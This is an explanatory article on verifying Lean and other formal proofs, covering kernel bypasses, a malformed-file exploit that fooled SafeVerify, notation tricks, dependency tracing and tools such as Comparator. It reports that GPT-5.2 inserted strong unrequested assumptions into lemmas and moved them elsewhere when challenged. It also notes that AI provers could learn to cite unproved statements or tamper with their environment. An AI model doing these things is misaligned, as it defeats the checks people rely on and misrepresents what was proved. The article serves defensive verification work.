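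The change makes native evaluation easier to inspect but no more reliable. The Trail of Bits proof worked in Lean 4.33.1, several versions after the change. But readers now had a specific claim to examine, in this case a false claim about one string, instead of a general notice that the proof trusted the compiler. The change also helps people who use other kernels, which could not check the older native proofs because they had no access to Lean's compiler. Those kernels can treat the new axioms like any others and check the rest of the proof.

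Native evaluation still has reasonable uses. The tactic `bv_decide`, which proves statements about fixed-length binary numbers, gets an answer and a certificate from an external solver. Compiled Lean code then checks the certificate, so the user must trust that code but not the solver. The reference describes such specific uses as generally trustworthy. It cautions more against letting an author evaluate arbitrary code, since the author can then search for an input on which the two definitions disagree. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise benchmarks to forbid `native_decide` or restrict it carefully. A ban will reject some correct proofs, but it is sensible for AI-written proofs that nobody has read.

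### Declarations that the kernel never checked

When a proof cites an earlier theorem, Lean looks up the theorem in its environment without confirming that the kernel has checked it. Metaprograms can change the environment directly. Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, showed that a few lines of code could store a bogus proof of `False`, the proposition that stands for a contradiction, without sending it to the kernel. Lean then accepted any theorem whose proof cited it.

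Lean's axiom report didn't expose the bogus proof. When Buzzard ran it on a theorem that used the proof, it listed no axioms. He wondered what would happen if he finished his own formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and somebody accused him of cheating this way. Limperg thought the most realistic danger was academic fraud, where someone hides the trick inside an impressive-looking tactic. Other participants pointed out that a badly written metaprogram could skip the kernel by accident.

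#### How replay works

Replay sends the stored declarations through a kernel again, apart from the build that produced them. Morrison had a working prototype within a day of Limperg's post. The tool that followed, lean4checker, works in these steps:

1. The user builds the project, and Lean writes its declarations and proof terms to `.olean` files.
2. lean4checker, running as a separate program, loads those files without running the project's metaprograms.
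3. It sends each declaration to Lean's kernel, which checks the proof term against the statement.
4. If the kernel rejects any declaration, the tool reports an error.

Morrison's prototype correctly rejected Limperg's example because the stored term was not a proof of `False`. Replay also catches some accidental bugs in Lean, such as errors in tracking checked declarations when Lean processes proofs in parallel.

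By default, the tool checks the declarations in one file and assumes that those in its imports are correct. The `--fresh` option rechecks the imports too, but it uses only one processor thread and can be much slower. Lean has included the tool as `leanchecker` since version 4.28, according to Lean's *Deprecated* notice. The notice also says that the tool is not an external checker, because it uses Lean's own kernel. A bug in that kernel can therefore affect both the build and the replay.

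Replay doesn't check that the required theorem is present, so every declaration in a file can pass even when that theorem is missing. Rute (2025) noted in *A better Lean checker* that lean4checker alone would not have caught the faulty DeepSeek proofs, in which Lean never stored the theorem.

#### Malformed compiled files

lean4checker also assumes that the `.olean` files are well formed. Lean loads these files quickly by copying their contents into memory more or less as they stand, without first checking that each object is one that ordinary Lean code could have created. A malicious author can take advantage of this.

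Hanson (2026), in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, used a malformed natural number to trigger a soundness bug in the Lean kernel. The kernel's fast-arithmetic code returned contradictory results for two comparisons involving this number, and Hanson used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The axiom report listed only `propext`, one of the three standard axioms. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify, which h1 uses for final validation, accepted the proof.

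Comparator rejected the proof. It exports the declarations as plain text and then reads them back, and this turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, so the proof no longer worked. SafeVerify's developer released a fix for this case within six hours. But Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, thought that other attacks of the same kind were almost certainly possible with specially made `.olean` files. He said the only consistent defence was not to load such files.

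#### Whether replay is worth the time

Xin and colleagues consider these attacks rare enough to ignore in ordinary AI-written proofs. Their checker, `verify_proof`, examines the statement and the axioms but skips replay, assuming that every stored declaration has already passed the kernel. This is partly why it was about 10 times as fast as SafeVerify and 99 times as fast as Comparator on the median request.

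The comparison with Comparator found no disagreement in 938 requests. This supports the choice for screening and training, where a system checks thousands of drafts and can tolerate an occasional error. It is weaker evidence for relying on the same choice to check a single proof of a famous conjecture. One unchecked declaration would make that proof worthless, so a few extra minutes or hours of checking are justified.

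#### Replay in Rocq and Isabelle

Rocq has a similar tool called `rocqchk`, which rechecks a compiled library and all the libraries it depends on. The Rocq manual recommends it for third-party libraries, which somebody might have forged, and as protection against custom tactics that produce incorrect compiled files. It can also list every assumption it finds, so one command can both replay the proofs and report their axioms. Like lean4checker, it doesn't check whether the notation is misleading.

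The manual also warns that if a user checks one library and then tells `rocqchk` to trust it while checking a second, an attacker could replace the first library between the two runs.

Isabelle doesn't need to store proofs, so there is usually nothing to replay, but it can record proof terms if the user asks. In *Isabelle's Metalogic*, Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021) wrote a checker for these terms and proved it correct in Isabelle. They ran it on theories in several logics, though they describe it as inefficient.

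Another option is to translate the proofs and check them in a different system. Blanqui announced a tool that exports Isabelle's main library to Dedukti, a language designed for exchanging proofs between systems. Isabelle took about 47 minutes to generate the proof terms, the translation took another 26 minutes, and checking the resulting 4.5 gigabytes took about 3 minutes. Lean already stores its proof terms, so its users avoid the slowest step.

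### A valid proof of a different statement

A project can have no missing proofs, no extra axioms and no unchecked declarations, and still prove the wrong thing. In Rute's example, a local instance makes `+` mean multiplication on the natural numbers. The theorem `1 + 0 = 0` is then true, because 1 × 0 is 0. The code builds, the axiom report shows nothing unusual, and lean4checker accepts it. Lean also displays the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`.

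Buzzard had argued in Limperg's thread that people could easily spot tricks with notation. Even if a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to a million lines, its statement would be short, and a reader could inspect only that. Eric Wieser replied that an instance that changes the meaning of `+` could be anywhere in the rest of the million lines. Lean can show which instances a statement uses, but the list often runs to thousands of lines.

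A theorem may also assume more than the line stating it shows, because Lean lets an author declare a hypothesis near the top of a file and include it in later theorems. Displaying the theorem's full type in Lean reveals the extra hypothesis.

Even hypotheses stated openly in a theorem can make its proof meaningless if they contradict each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an example from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, that involved the smallest period of a sequence. The Lean version expressed "smallest" with a condition that was impossible to satisfy, so a prover could derive the conclusion from the contradictory hypotheses without doing any combinatorics.

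Comparator protects against changes the prover makes. Someone writes the required theorem in a trusted challenge file, and the tool checks that the submitted theorem matches it exactly, including every definition the statement uses. It would reject Rute's example because `+` means addition in the challenge file and multiplication in the submission. It would not catch the CombiBench error if the challenge file contained the same impossible condition. To find that error, someone has to examine the hypotheses or run a tool that tries to derive a contradiction from them.

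## How is a citation of an unapproved result detected?

Almost every formal proof cites results that its author didn't prove, so a checker has to find out which results a proof uses and whether the rules allow them. The rules depend on the purpose of the check. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can accept a lemma from any library once the kernel has checked it, but someone running a benchmark may have to reject the same lemma because it makes the problem trivial.

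| What the proof cites | What is at risk | What reveals it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An axiom outside the permitted list | Validity | The axiom report, which names the axiom |
| A theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof | Validity | The axiom report, which lists `sorryAx` |
| A proved theorem from an unreviewed library | The meaning of any of the library's definitions that the main statement uses | A list of the files the proof depends on |
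| The target theorem itself, or another result the test forbids | The fairness of the test | A list of the results the proof depends on |

Lean checks only that an axiom's statement is well formed. The *Axioms* section of Lean's language manual therefore warns that false or contradictory axioms undermine the proofs built on them. A theorem with `sorry` carries the same risk but is easier to mistake for an established result because its declaration begins with `theorem`. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection states open problems this way so that people can try to fill in the proofs. A prover that imports such a file can cite a famous conjecture as if it were a lemma.

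A lemma proved in an unreviewed library is still a theorem. Suppose a library defines `IsPrime n` to mean that n is odd, and proves that `IsPrime` holds for the product of any two such numbers. The lemma is true, but it would be false if `IsPrime` meant prime. It can't lead to a false theorem about Mathlib's primes, because the prover would first have to show that the two definitions agree, and the kernel would reject any attempt. The definition does harm when the main theorem's statement uses `IsPrime`, because readers will think the theorem is about primes.

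Citing the target theorem is a problem only in a test. If a benchmark asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes and lets the prover import all of Mathlib, the prover can answer in one line with `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`. That proof is valid, but it shows only that the prover could supply the theorem's name.

### Following the dependencies

A stored theorem's type and proof term contain the full names of all the other declarations they use, and so do a definition's type and body. A program can therefore trace what a theorem depends on:

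1. Put the target theorem on a list of declarations to examine.
2. Take a declaration from the list and read its type and its proof term or body.
3. Add every declaration named there that has not been on the list before.
4. Record the file that created the declaration and whether it is an axiom.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

The search through a theorem's dependencies always ends, because the environment holds a finite number of declarations and the program examines each one only once, however many proofs cite it. The program can check the axioms it finds against a permitted list, the files against an approved library, and the names against any forbidden results. If it also records which declaration led to each new one, it can show the path from the theorem to the unapproved declaration.

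Lean's axiom report comes from the same kind of search, but it contains only the axioms.

HOL Light keeps no proof terms, so an outsider cannot trace a finished theorem this way. A user can list all the axioms assumed in the session, but the list doesn't show which theorems depend on them.

### A conjecture two steps away

This small project has five declarations in five files. The last column leaves out everything from Mathlib and the standard axioms.

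| Declaration | File | Content | Uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `SumOfThreePrimes` | `Defs.lean` | Definition: n is the sum of three primes | – |
| `goldbach` | `Conjectures.lean` | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | `sorryAx` |
| `odd_sub_three` | `Parity.lean` | If n is odd and above 5, then n − 3 is even | – |
| `two_primes` | `Helpers.lean` | If n is odd and above 5, then n − 3 is the sum of two primes | `odd_sub_three`, `goldbach` |
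| `three_primes` | `Main.lean` | Every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes | `SumOfThreePrimes`, `two_primes` |

The proof of `three_primes` takes the two primes from `two_primes` and adds 3 as the third. Lean compiles `Main.lean` without a warning, and the file contains neither the word `sorry` nor the name `goldbach`.

The search starts from `three_primes` and finds that it uses `SumOfThreePrimes` and `two_primes`. The definition `SumOfThreePrimes` depends only on Mathlib. `two_primes` uses `odd_sub_three`, which has a complete proof, and `goldbach`, which uses `sorryAx`. The axiom report for `three_primes` therefore includes `sorryAx`, but it doesn't show where the gap is. The recorded path from `three_primes` through `two_primes` and `goldbach` to `sorryAx` shows that the gap is in `goldbach`.

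Testing the theorem on particular numbers would never expose this gap, because the theorem is true. Harald Helfgott proved it in 2013 without assuming Goldbach's conjecture.

If `Conjectures.lean` declared `goldbach` as an axiom, no file in the project would produce a warning, but the axiom report would list `goldbach` by name. If the file contained a complete proof of `goldbach`, the report would list only standard axioms, and `three_primes` would be properly proved. Someone who had approved only Mathlib would still want to know that the proof used other files, and would need the list of files to find out.

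A narrower search finds the definitions that a reader has to check. It starts from the theorem's type alone and follows the types and bodies of definitions. When it reaches a theorem, it skips the proof, because a proof can't change what a statement means. In the example, this search reaches `SumOfThreePrimes` and some Mathlib definitions, but not `goldbach`. A reader who wants to know what `three_primes` means can ignore `Conjectures.lean`, even though the proof depends on it.

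### Why searching the source text fails

Authors often don't name the lemmas they use. The tactic `simp`, for example, simplifies a goal with lemmas that library authors have marked for it, and Mathlib has thousands of these. If somebody had marked `two_primes` for use by an automatic tactic, the proof in `Main.lean` could have depended on it without naming it. Similarly, a proof that contains a `+` sign may use an instance, declared in another file, that gives the sign its meaning. The proof term contains the names in both cases.

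A text search also produces false alarms, for example when a file imports a library that the proof doesn't use. A file can import far more than its theorem depends on. The file that states the AI-written classification of finite simple groups imports over 250,000 lines of the Tau Ceti library, but according to Xena, about 5,600 of those lines matter for the definitions.

Tracing the proof term detects only citations, so a prover can avoid detection by copying a forbidden proof into its own file under a new name. Tracing also won't reveal that an unapproved tactic was used unless the resulting term cites something from the tactic's library. Neither copying a proof nor using an unapproved tactic affects whether the theorem is true. But copying is cheating in a test that forbids certain results, so the organizers have to check for it separately.

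### Rute's proposal to track axioms for each declaration

In May 2025, Rute proposed an official Lean checker that would recheck proof terms, compare the theorem with a trusted reference, and report the axioms behind each declaration. Eric Wieser had suggested a simpler check of whether a proof used only the three standard axioms. Rute wanted more detail because people have legitimate uses for other axioms, and he cited the benchmark CombiBench, which had some in its problems.

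Let D(d) be the set of declarations named in the type and the proof or body of a declaration d. The set of axioms that d depends on, A(d), is the union of A(e) for every e in D(d), plus d itself if d is an axiom. A program that works upwards from the axioms needs to calculate each set only once.

If we leave out the standard axioms, A(d) in the example is {`sorryAx`} for `goldbach`, `two_primes` and `three_primes`, and empty for the other two declarations. The author can therefore keep the parity lemma whether or not the conjecture is ever proved.

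Rute also wanted the checker to handle blueprint projects, which divide a large theorem into lemmas and leave some temporarily unproved. The checker would accept a theorem that relied on those known gaps but reject a theorem that added a new gap. An ordinary axiom report can't distinguish these cases, because every `sorry` appears as the same `sorryAx`. One solution is to stop the search at each permitted gap and record the gap's name. With `goldbach` on the permitted list, the result for `three_primes` is {`goldbach`}. If the prover had left another lemma unproved, `sorryAx` would appear as well.

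Rute did not want the new checker to rely on Lean's existing axiom command, which he described as user-interface code that might have bugs. Niels Voss added that a project's own code can change what the command does. Rute thought that if the new checker missed an axiom, Lean's developers should treat the failure as seriously as a kernel bug.

Chris Bailey doubted that one tool could serve everyone. He thought a full recheck suited high-profile claims but was too slow for training an AI or grading many short exercises. The difference in speed between AXLE and Comparator supports his view.

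Lean's developers later released Comparator, which covers much of the proposal. It checks a proof's axioms against a permitted list but doesn't restrict which libraries the proof may cite. According to The Lean Language Reference, submitted proofs may rely on other imported results, so anyone who wants to limit proofs to an approved library has to enforce that limit separately.

### Import lists and fixed versions

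The simplest way to enforce an approved library is to list the files that a proof may import. A program can read the import lines without running any of the author's code, but it has to follow them from file to file, because a permitted file might import one that isn't. This rule is stricter than tracing the proof, since it rejects a project that imports an unapproved library even if the proof uses nothing from it.

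Palomar, a public registry of Lean-verified results, applies different rules to the statement and the proof. The author puts the statement in a challenge file of at most 1,000 lines. Everything that file imports, directly or indirectly, must come from Lean itself, Mathlib, Tau Ceti or the computer science library CSLib. Palomar prominently flags imports from Tau Ceti and CSLib because they add to what the reader has to trust. The proof can use any other library, as long as the author fixes its version. This division makes sense because the kernel can check an unfamiliar library's lemmas but can't check whether a definition has the intended meaning. Readers who want a stricter rule can filter Palomar's *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics* for results that use only Mathlib.

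A Mathlib-only rule would exclude many important statements, because Mathlib doesn't yet have the definitions they need. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (December 2025), Rute asked for challenge files of open problems that import nothing outside Mathlib. Joseph Myers replied that people would first have to move more definitions into Mathlib. Formal Conjectures alone had over 4,000 lines of supporting files still to be moved.

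#### Fixing the version

A library's name doesn't identify its contents. An author could submit a modified copy of Mathlib that has an extra lemma or a changed definition but keeps the usual file names. Palomar therefore requires the full 40-character hash of the submitted version. The version-control system Git calculates this short code from the files and their history, so changing a single character in any file produces a different hash. Checkers can also compare the hashes of individual files with those of the official copies. The auditors of the 2026 Riemann hypothesis proof also used file hashes.

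A matching hash shows that the files are the ones somebody examined, so it gives no more assurance than that examination did. Tau Ceti tells its users to choose versions with an official tag, because its other versions have had no security audit. Palomar accepts only tagged versions.

#### Checking the files outside the list

Approving a library also determines where a checker can stop. In September 2025, an AI system called Gauss had just produced a long Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, pointed out that SafeVerify, then the best available tool in his view, trusted any file the submission imported without checking it. In a project with many files, most of the new proofs could be in those imports.

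Carneiro explained how to close this gap. A user can replay every file in the project separately, down to the ones that somebody has already checked, and combine the results. Rute suggested a procedure for the whole project:

- Trace the main theorem and its definitions.
- Copy the theorem and definitions into a template, with `sorry` in place of any proofs, and read it.
- Run lean4checker on the complete project.
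- Use SafeVerify or a similar tool to compare the template with the final version.

The reading can be short. The statement of the strong prime number theorem used only one definition from outside Mathlib.

### Keeping benchmark problems out of the answers

A benchmark has to state its problems without letting provers cite the statements. How the file declares a problem decides whether that is possible.

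| Declaration of a problem P | Can a later proof cite it as a result? | What the axiom report then lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `axiom h : P` | Yes | `h` |
| `theorem h : P := sorry` | Yes | `sorryAx` |
| `proof_wanted h : P` | No | – |
| `def H : Prop := P` | No, it only names the statement | – |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend stating unproved results with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`, because `proof_wanted` checks that the statement is well formed but adds nothing to the environment. They warn that if the statement were added, a prover trained by reinforcement learning could learn to cite it. Comparator's challenge files use `sorry`, but this is safe as long as `sorryAx` is not on the list of permitted axioms.

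An axiom in a problem file is worse. If the grader permits it, every prover can cite it, and a false one would make every problem in that file trivial. If the grader forbids it, a prover that uses it as intended will fail. A hypothesis in the theorem can usually supply the same information without affecting which axioms are permitted. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran an automatic check on 13 versions of five benchmarks, all 199 of its warnings about axioms came from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems from DeepSeek. The version of CombiBench they tested produced none, although Rute had seen axioms in that benchmark in 2025.

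#### Results from later in the library

Benchmarks that draw problems from an existing library need another rule. The library contains the answer to each problem and later results that may make the problem easy. If the problem is a lemma from the middle of Mathlib, a theorem from the end may imply it in one step. The kernel accepts a proof that cites the later theorem because that theorem is already in the environment.

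Older benchmarks dealt with this by restricting the premises (earlier results) that a proof may use. LeanDojo, for example, works out which premises were available where the theorem appears, namely those earlier in the same file and those in its imports. In Metamath, the order of the database enforces the restriction, because a proof can refer only to statements that come before it.

The restriction fails if the library has the same theorem twice under different names. A checker can look for an identical statement, but it's much harder to recognize a more general theorem that includes the target as a special case.

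Fixing the library version also helps. When the first version of the benchmark ProofNet came out, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so one problem spelled out the condition. A later version of the benchmark used Mathlib's new definition, which gave provers many more lemmas to cite for the same mathematical question. Scores from before and after such a change are hard to compare.

#### Tests that leave the proof open

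Some tests let participants add whatever lemmas they need. For example, Paradigm's contest to improve a verified compiler for programs on the Ethereum blockchain fixed the main theorems, the Lean version and an important dependency, but let participants rewrite every internal proof. The axiom reports for the two correctness theorems had to list exactly the three standard axioms.

Lean Eval, a benchmark for formal mathematics, counts a problem as solved only if Comparator accepts the solution. According to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, one submission, a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, had 1.2 million lines. A reader would learn little about a proof of that size from its import list, since almost everything the proof relies on is new.

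### Results from papers that a proof assumes

A research paper often relies on theorems from other papers that nobody has formalized. Formalizing them could take far more work than the paper itself, so authors sometimes assume them. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, offers a basic set of prompts for papers under 150 pages that are self-contained apart from Mathlib. For other papers, the author has to decide how to treat the missing results.

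A proof can use an outside result by declaring it as an axiom. Rute accepts this when the result is important and too hard to verify in Lean, but he thinks each axiom makes the proof "twice as hard to trust". By that measure, a proof with five extra axioms is 32 times as hard to trust as one with none.

The other way is to make it a hypothesis:

```
theorem main (h : DeepTheorem) : Conclusion
```

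The kernel has then checked that `DeepTheorem` implies `Conclusion`, an implication that holds whether or not `DeepTheorem` is true. Liehr and colleagues write that a Lean certificate "says that a conclusion follows from the assumptions".

A result assumed as an axiom appears in the axiom report but not in the theorem's statement, while one assumed as a hypothesis appears only in the statement. A reader who checks only the report could therefore miss the hypothesis and believe that `main` proves `Conclusion` unconditionally. A dependency search does find `DeepTheorem`, but only as an ordinary definition.

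An AI can introduce hypotheses that nobody asked for. In early 2026, Shreyas Srinivas tried to use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to formalize a theorem about distributed computing. The model first added very strong assumptions to important internal lemmas. When he objected, it moved them to higher lemmas or changed the definitions.

If an internal lemma has an extra hypothesis, any proof that applies the lemma has to prove that hypothesis or assume it too. An unproved hypothesis therefore ends up in the statement of the main theorem, where readers can find it without going through the internal lemmas. They also have to read the definitions used in that statement, because a definition can contain an assumption. For example, if a file defines a "network" as something that satisfies the missing theorem, then every theorem about networks assumes that theorem.

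### Mathlib and Tau Ceti as sources

Tau Ceti, which began in July 2026, relies on AI for most of the review that people do for Mathlib. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative support its development.

| | Mathlib | Tau Ceti |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the direction | People | People, through published roadmaps |
| Who writes the code | Mostly people | AI systems |
| Who reviews the code | Human experts | AI systems, following rules that people write |
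| Who checks the proofs | Lean's kernel | Lean's kernel |

According to the Lean FRO, AI reviewers judge every proposed change to Tau Ceti before it can join the library. Their instructions are to look for wrong formalizations and for statements that are true only because their hypotheses are impossible. A proposed change can add at most 3,000 lines. Automatic checks also trace the axioms that the library's declarations depend on, whether directly or through other declarations.

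The difference in review matters a great deal for definitions but little for lemmas, because the same kernel has checked all the lemmas. According to Tau Ceti's own description, AI-written definitions are "a priori, untrustworthy". Its developers are working on tools to audit long chains of definitions. They also expect trust to grow as AI systems prove more theorems about each definition, because a wrong definition of a group, for example, would probably make some standard theorem about groups impossible to prove.

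That is reasonable evidence, though it depends on choosing theorems that would fail if the definition were wrong. The false `IsPrime` from earlier would pass a test based on "the product of two odd numbers is odd" but fail one based on "2 is prime".

Tau Ceti follows Mathlib's design decisions and builds on its latest version, but results don't move automatically from Tau Ceti to Mathlib. Tau Ceti's developers won't submit code to Mathlib. Mathlib's contributors can take and revise whatever code they find useful, and that code then goes through human review.

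### The dispute over libraries built quickly by AI

In *sloplib*, five months before Tau Ceti began, Buzzard (2026) asked other Lean users what would go wrong if AI wrote and maintained a large, badly written extension of Mathlib. He asked because AI systems were solving Erdős problems in Lean but couldn't work on the Langlands program, a major network of conjectures connecting number theory with other fields. Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state the program's problems.

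Several people thought the library would become too expensive to run. Anne Baanen expected it to need many powerful machines just to compile. Myers suspected the waste would multiply, because AI tends to write proofs, lemmas and whole theories in several slightly different versions. If each level of a development is ten times as long as necessary, a development with n levels could be 10ⁿ times as long as necessary. Buzzard replied that the field had a lot of money.

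The argument about definitions was harder to settle. Buzzard thought people could check the important ones quickly. Chris Henson, who mostly reads formalized computer science, said he put significant effort into checking any definition an AI had helped write. Chris Birkbeck worried about the effect on Mathlib, because people might not bother to improve a result that already existed in the AI library, and those who did might get no credit.

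Others thought human review was the wrong use of scarce time. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman supported a proposal for an AI library that would accept any change that passed automatic checks, because time spent reviewing it would be taken from Mathlib.

By October 2026, Buzzard was among seven formalization experts who had publicly opposed rushing formalization. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) supported formalizing most of mathematics with the help of AI, but argued that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". A failed project could waste millions of dollars and make a better one harder to start.

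Avigad and colleagues' main example was a proof about sphere packing in higher dimensions. The company Math, Inc. had used AI to complete a formalization that a group of mathematicians was already working on. The mathematicians tried to clean up the AI's code for the 8-dimensional case, but found it easier to throw it away and write their own version, still with AI's help. Avigad and colleagues also expected Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting use.

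These examples are good evidence that AI-written code can be hard to reuse, but they don't show that it is wrong, and the seven experts don't suggest that it is. A checker can accept a lemma from a poorly written library if the kernel accepts it, so only the objection about definitions affects whether a theorem that cites the library means what it appears to mean.

In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a 16-million-line Lean version of a roughly 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom wants researchers and AI systems to import the library's definitions and theorems into new proofs. Every declaration has a tag that links it to the corresponding passage in the original. Nobody is likely to read all 16 million lines, but someone who cites the library can trace the definitions used in their own theorem and compare them with the original passages.

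## How does a checker confirm that the right theorem was proved?

Tracing a proof's dependencies starts from a theorem in the submitter's file, and that theorem may not be the one requested. Because the submitter wrote the file, its theorem names and notation can't confirm that the theorem is the right one. A checker needs a separate copy of the required statement from a source the submitter doesn't control.

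This problem is older than AI provers. It arose with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, because outsiders wrote parts of that proof for money.

### Adams's audit of the Kepler proof

Hales, who led the project, divided its main text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. About ten people had their work accepted. Hales reran each script and accepted it if it added no axioms and proved the agreed statement under the agreed name.

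Adams described tools for checking such a project independently in *Flyspecking Flyspeck* (2014) and set out a full procedure in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016). He argued that an auditor should assume malicious intent, since a contributor who knew a way around the kernel might use it to earn more money or recognition.

To show how hard a trick is to spot, Adams doctored one of the project's lemmas. The true lemma has (sin a · sin b)² in a denominator. He changed the exponent to 4, which makes the lemma false, and HOL Light still accepted the proof. HOL Light scripts are OCaml programs, and OCaml has an undocumented function that gets around its type checker. One of the project's helper functions used it. Adams used that helper to pass off the false rule x⁴ = x² as a theorem, which took one extra line and a short change to another. A reader would have had to notice these edits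 in a project of about 450,000 lines.

Adams therefore advised auditors not to read the scripts. They should record the basic steps of the proof, replay them in a second system that they trust, and then examine only that system's display settings, its axioms, and the final theorem with its definitions. He tried this on the main text, using HOL Zero, a small proof assistant designed to be trustworthy. Running and exporting the proof took about 7 hours, and replaying it took another 6. HOL Zero listed no new axioms and displayed the same final theorem as HOL Light. The doctored lemma could not have been exported, because its script fails to build in the version of HOL Light that records proofs.

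The part left for a person to read was short. The formal statement concerns any set of points at least 2 apart, which are the centres of non-overlapping spheres of radius 1. For each such set, there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, a ball of radius r around the origin contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the points. Dividing by r³ bounds the density by π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r approaches zero, which leaves Kepler's bound of π/√18, or about 74%.

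The audit was only partial. The main text's final theorem assumes the results of the project's other parts, which took about 5,000 hours of computing. Adams had also worked on the project, so he didn't count his audit as independent.

He also pointed out that, with any replay tool, learning that a proof has passed is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know which theorem it proves. At the time, Rocq's separate checker could print the names of the theorems it had checked but not their statements.

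### The challenge file

In Adams's procedure, a person reads the final theorem after the proof has passed. With Lean's strict checkers, a person reads the challenge file first and can then use it for any number of submissions.

The comparison has to catch symbols whose meaning has changed, such as the `+` that meant multiplication. In a similar example from Xin and colleagues, a file defines its own function called `sqrt`, which returns its input, and proves `sqrt 4 = 4`.

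A challenge file for the three-primes theorem from the previous section could look like this:

```
import Mathlib

def SumOfThreePrimes (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ p q r : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ r.Prime ∧ n = p + q + r

theorem three_primes (n : ℕ) (hn : Odd n) (h : 5 < n) :
    SumOfThreePrimes n := sorry
```

The solution must contain a theorem with the same name and statement, and it may add any lemmas and definitions that the proof needs.

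In *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark based on advanced mathematics textbooks, the AI agent works in a disposable copy of the project. It can read the challenge, the supporting definitions and the build settings, but the graders take back only its proof file and an optional folder of lemmas, so editing its copy of the challenge doesn't affect the grade.

### Comparator step by step

Comparator also needs a short configuration file. For the example, it would be:

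```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["three_primes"],
  "permitted_axioms":
    ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The theorem names and permitted axioms correspond to the two conditions that Hales set for his contributors. The last line adds a second check with nanoda, an independently written kernel. A configuration can list several theorems. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026), which rechecked the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, listed five.

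According to the documentation of Lean FRO's *Comparator*, the tool then works in six steps:

1. It builds the challenge in a sandbox. Code running there can read the computer's files but can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files.
2. It exports the compiled challenge as plain text, also in a sandbox.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the required theorems in the two exports, along with every declaration that their statements use.
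5. It checks that the solution's proofs use only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel, and in nanoda if the user has asked for that.

Step 4 detects changes that a build can't. If a solver changes `5 < n` to `7 < n`, the theorem's type changes and Comparator rejects the solution. A subtler change would remove the three primality conditions from `SumOfThreePrimes`. The line that states the theorem would look the same, but Comparator would detect the change in the definition's body. The comparison continues through Mathlib's definitions of primes and odd numbers down to Lean's core declarations, so an altered copy of Mathlib would fail too. The fake `sqrt` fails at this step because the challenge refers to Mathlib's function and the solution refers to a different one.

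The proof can take any form. If it relied on an unproved `goldbach`, step 5 would show `sorryAx`. If a metaprogram had stored a theorem without a kernel check, step 6 would show that the proof term was missing or wrong.

The sandbox and the export guard against code that runs during the build, which could otherwise rewrite the challenge or print a false verdict. Comparator computes its verdict from text files, outside the sandbox, after the submitter's code has finished running.

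*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) adds another safeguard for a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by Erdős. The AI works in one container (an isolated software environment), and Comparator runs in another that has a clean copy of Lean. Neither container has network access, and only the submission's source text passes between them, so if the AI tampered with its own copy of Lean or Mathlib, the check would not be affected.

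Current versions of Lean have a `lake comparator` command for this check. For proofs that might be malicious, The Lean Language Reference recommends adding the `--paranoid` option, which uses several kernels and requires all of them to accept the proof.

### What the user still has to trust

Comparator's verdict depends on several assumptions:

- The challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings are trustworthy, and the statement means what its author intended.
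- Nobody has already compiled the submission on the same machine without a sandbox.
- The sandbox works, and the user isn't running Comparator with administrator rights.
- Comparator's own code is correct.
- Lean's logic is sound, and no single bug affects all the kernels in use.

The sandbox has had at least one known weakness, which users on Linux versions before 7.1 have to block by starting Comparator through an extra command. A second implementation of the comparison helps with the worry about Comparator's own code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, matched the proof's statements against a challenge using con-leche, a separate kernel with its own version of the comparison.

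The assumption about earlier compiling confused users the most. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), Boris Alexeev, who had worked on several Erdős problems with AI, pointed out that he compiled his solution files repeatedly while writing them. Henrik Böving confirmed that the assumption was there because code in a solution could alter the challenge file during a build. Authors can still compile their work as often as they like, as long as the final check uses a fresh machine and a challenge file from a safe source.

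Rute thought Comparator was worth running even when a user broke this rule. An author can extract a challenge file from a finished proof, so that readers have a short statement to inspect, and Comparator still checks the axioms and the proof. He thought the AI systems of December 2025 could not carry out the attack that the rule prevents. That judgment is a year old, and AI systems have since become much better at finding software vulnerabilities. De Moura reported in October 2026 that AI agents were very effective at finding them in Lean's kernel. A fresh machine costs little, so there is no good reason to skip it for an important proof.

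### SafeVerify and verify_proof

SafeVerify, which h1 uses, makes a similar comparison on compiled files, without exporting anything. After replaying both files, it looks up each of the challenge's declarations in the submission. The name, kind and type must match, and so must the body of any finished definition. SafeVerify also checks the axioms.

Besides skipping the imports, *SafeVerify* leaves sandboxing to the user, according to its documentation. It also loads compiled files, which is another weakness. The malformed number described earlier got past SafeVerify, but Comparator's export step stopped it. Böving explained in Hanson's thread that he had designed Comparator to treat both source and compiled files as hostile.

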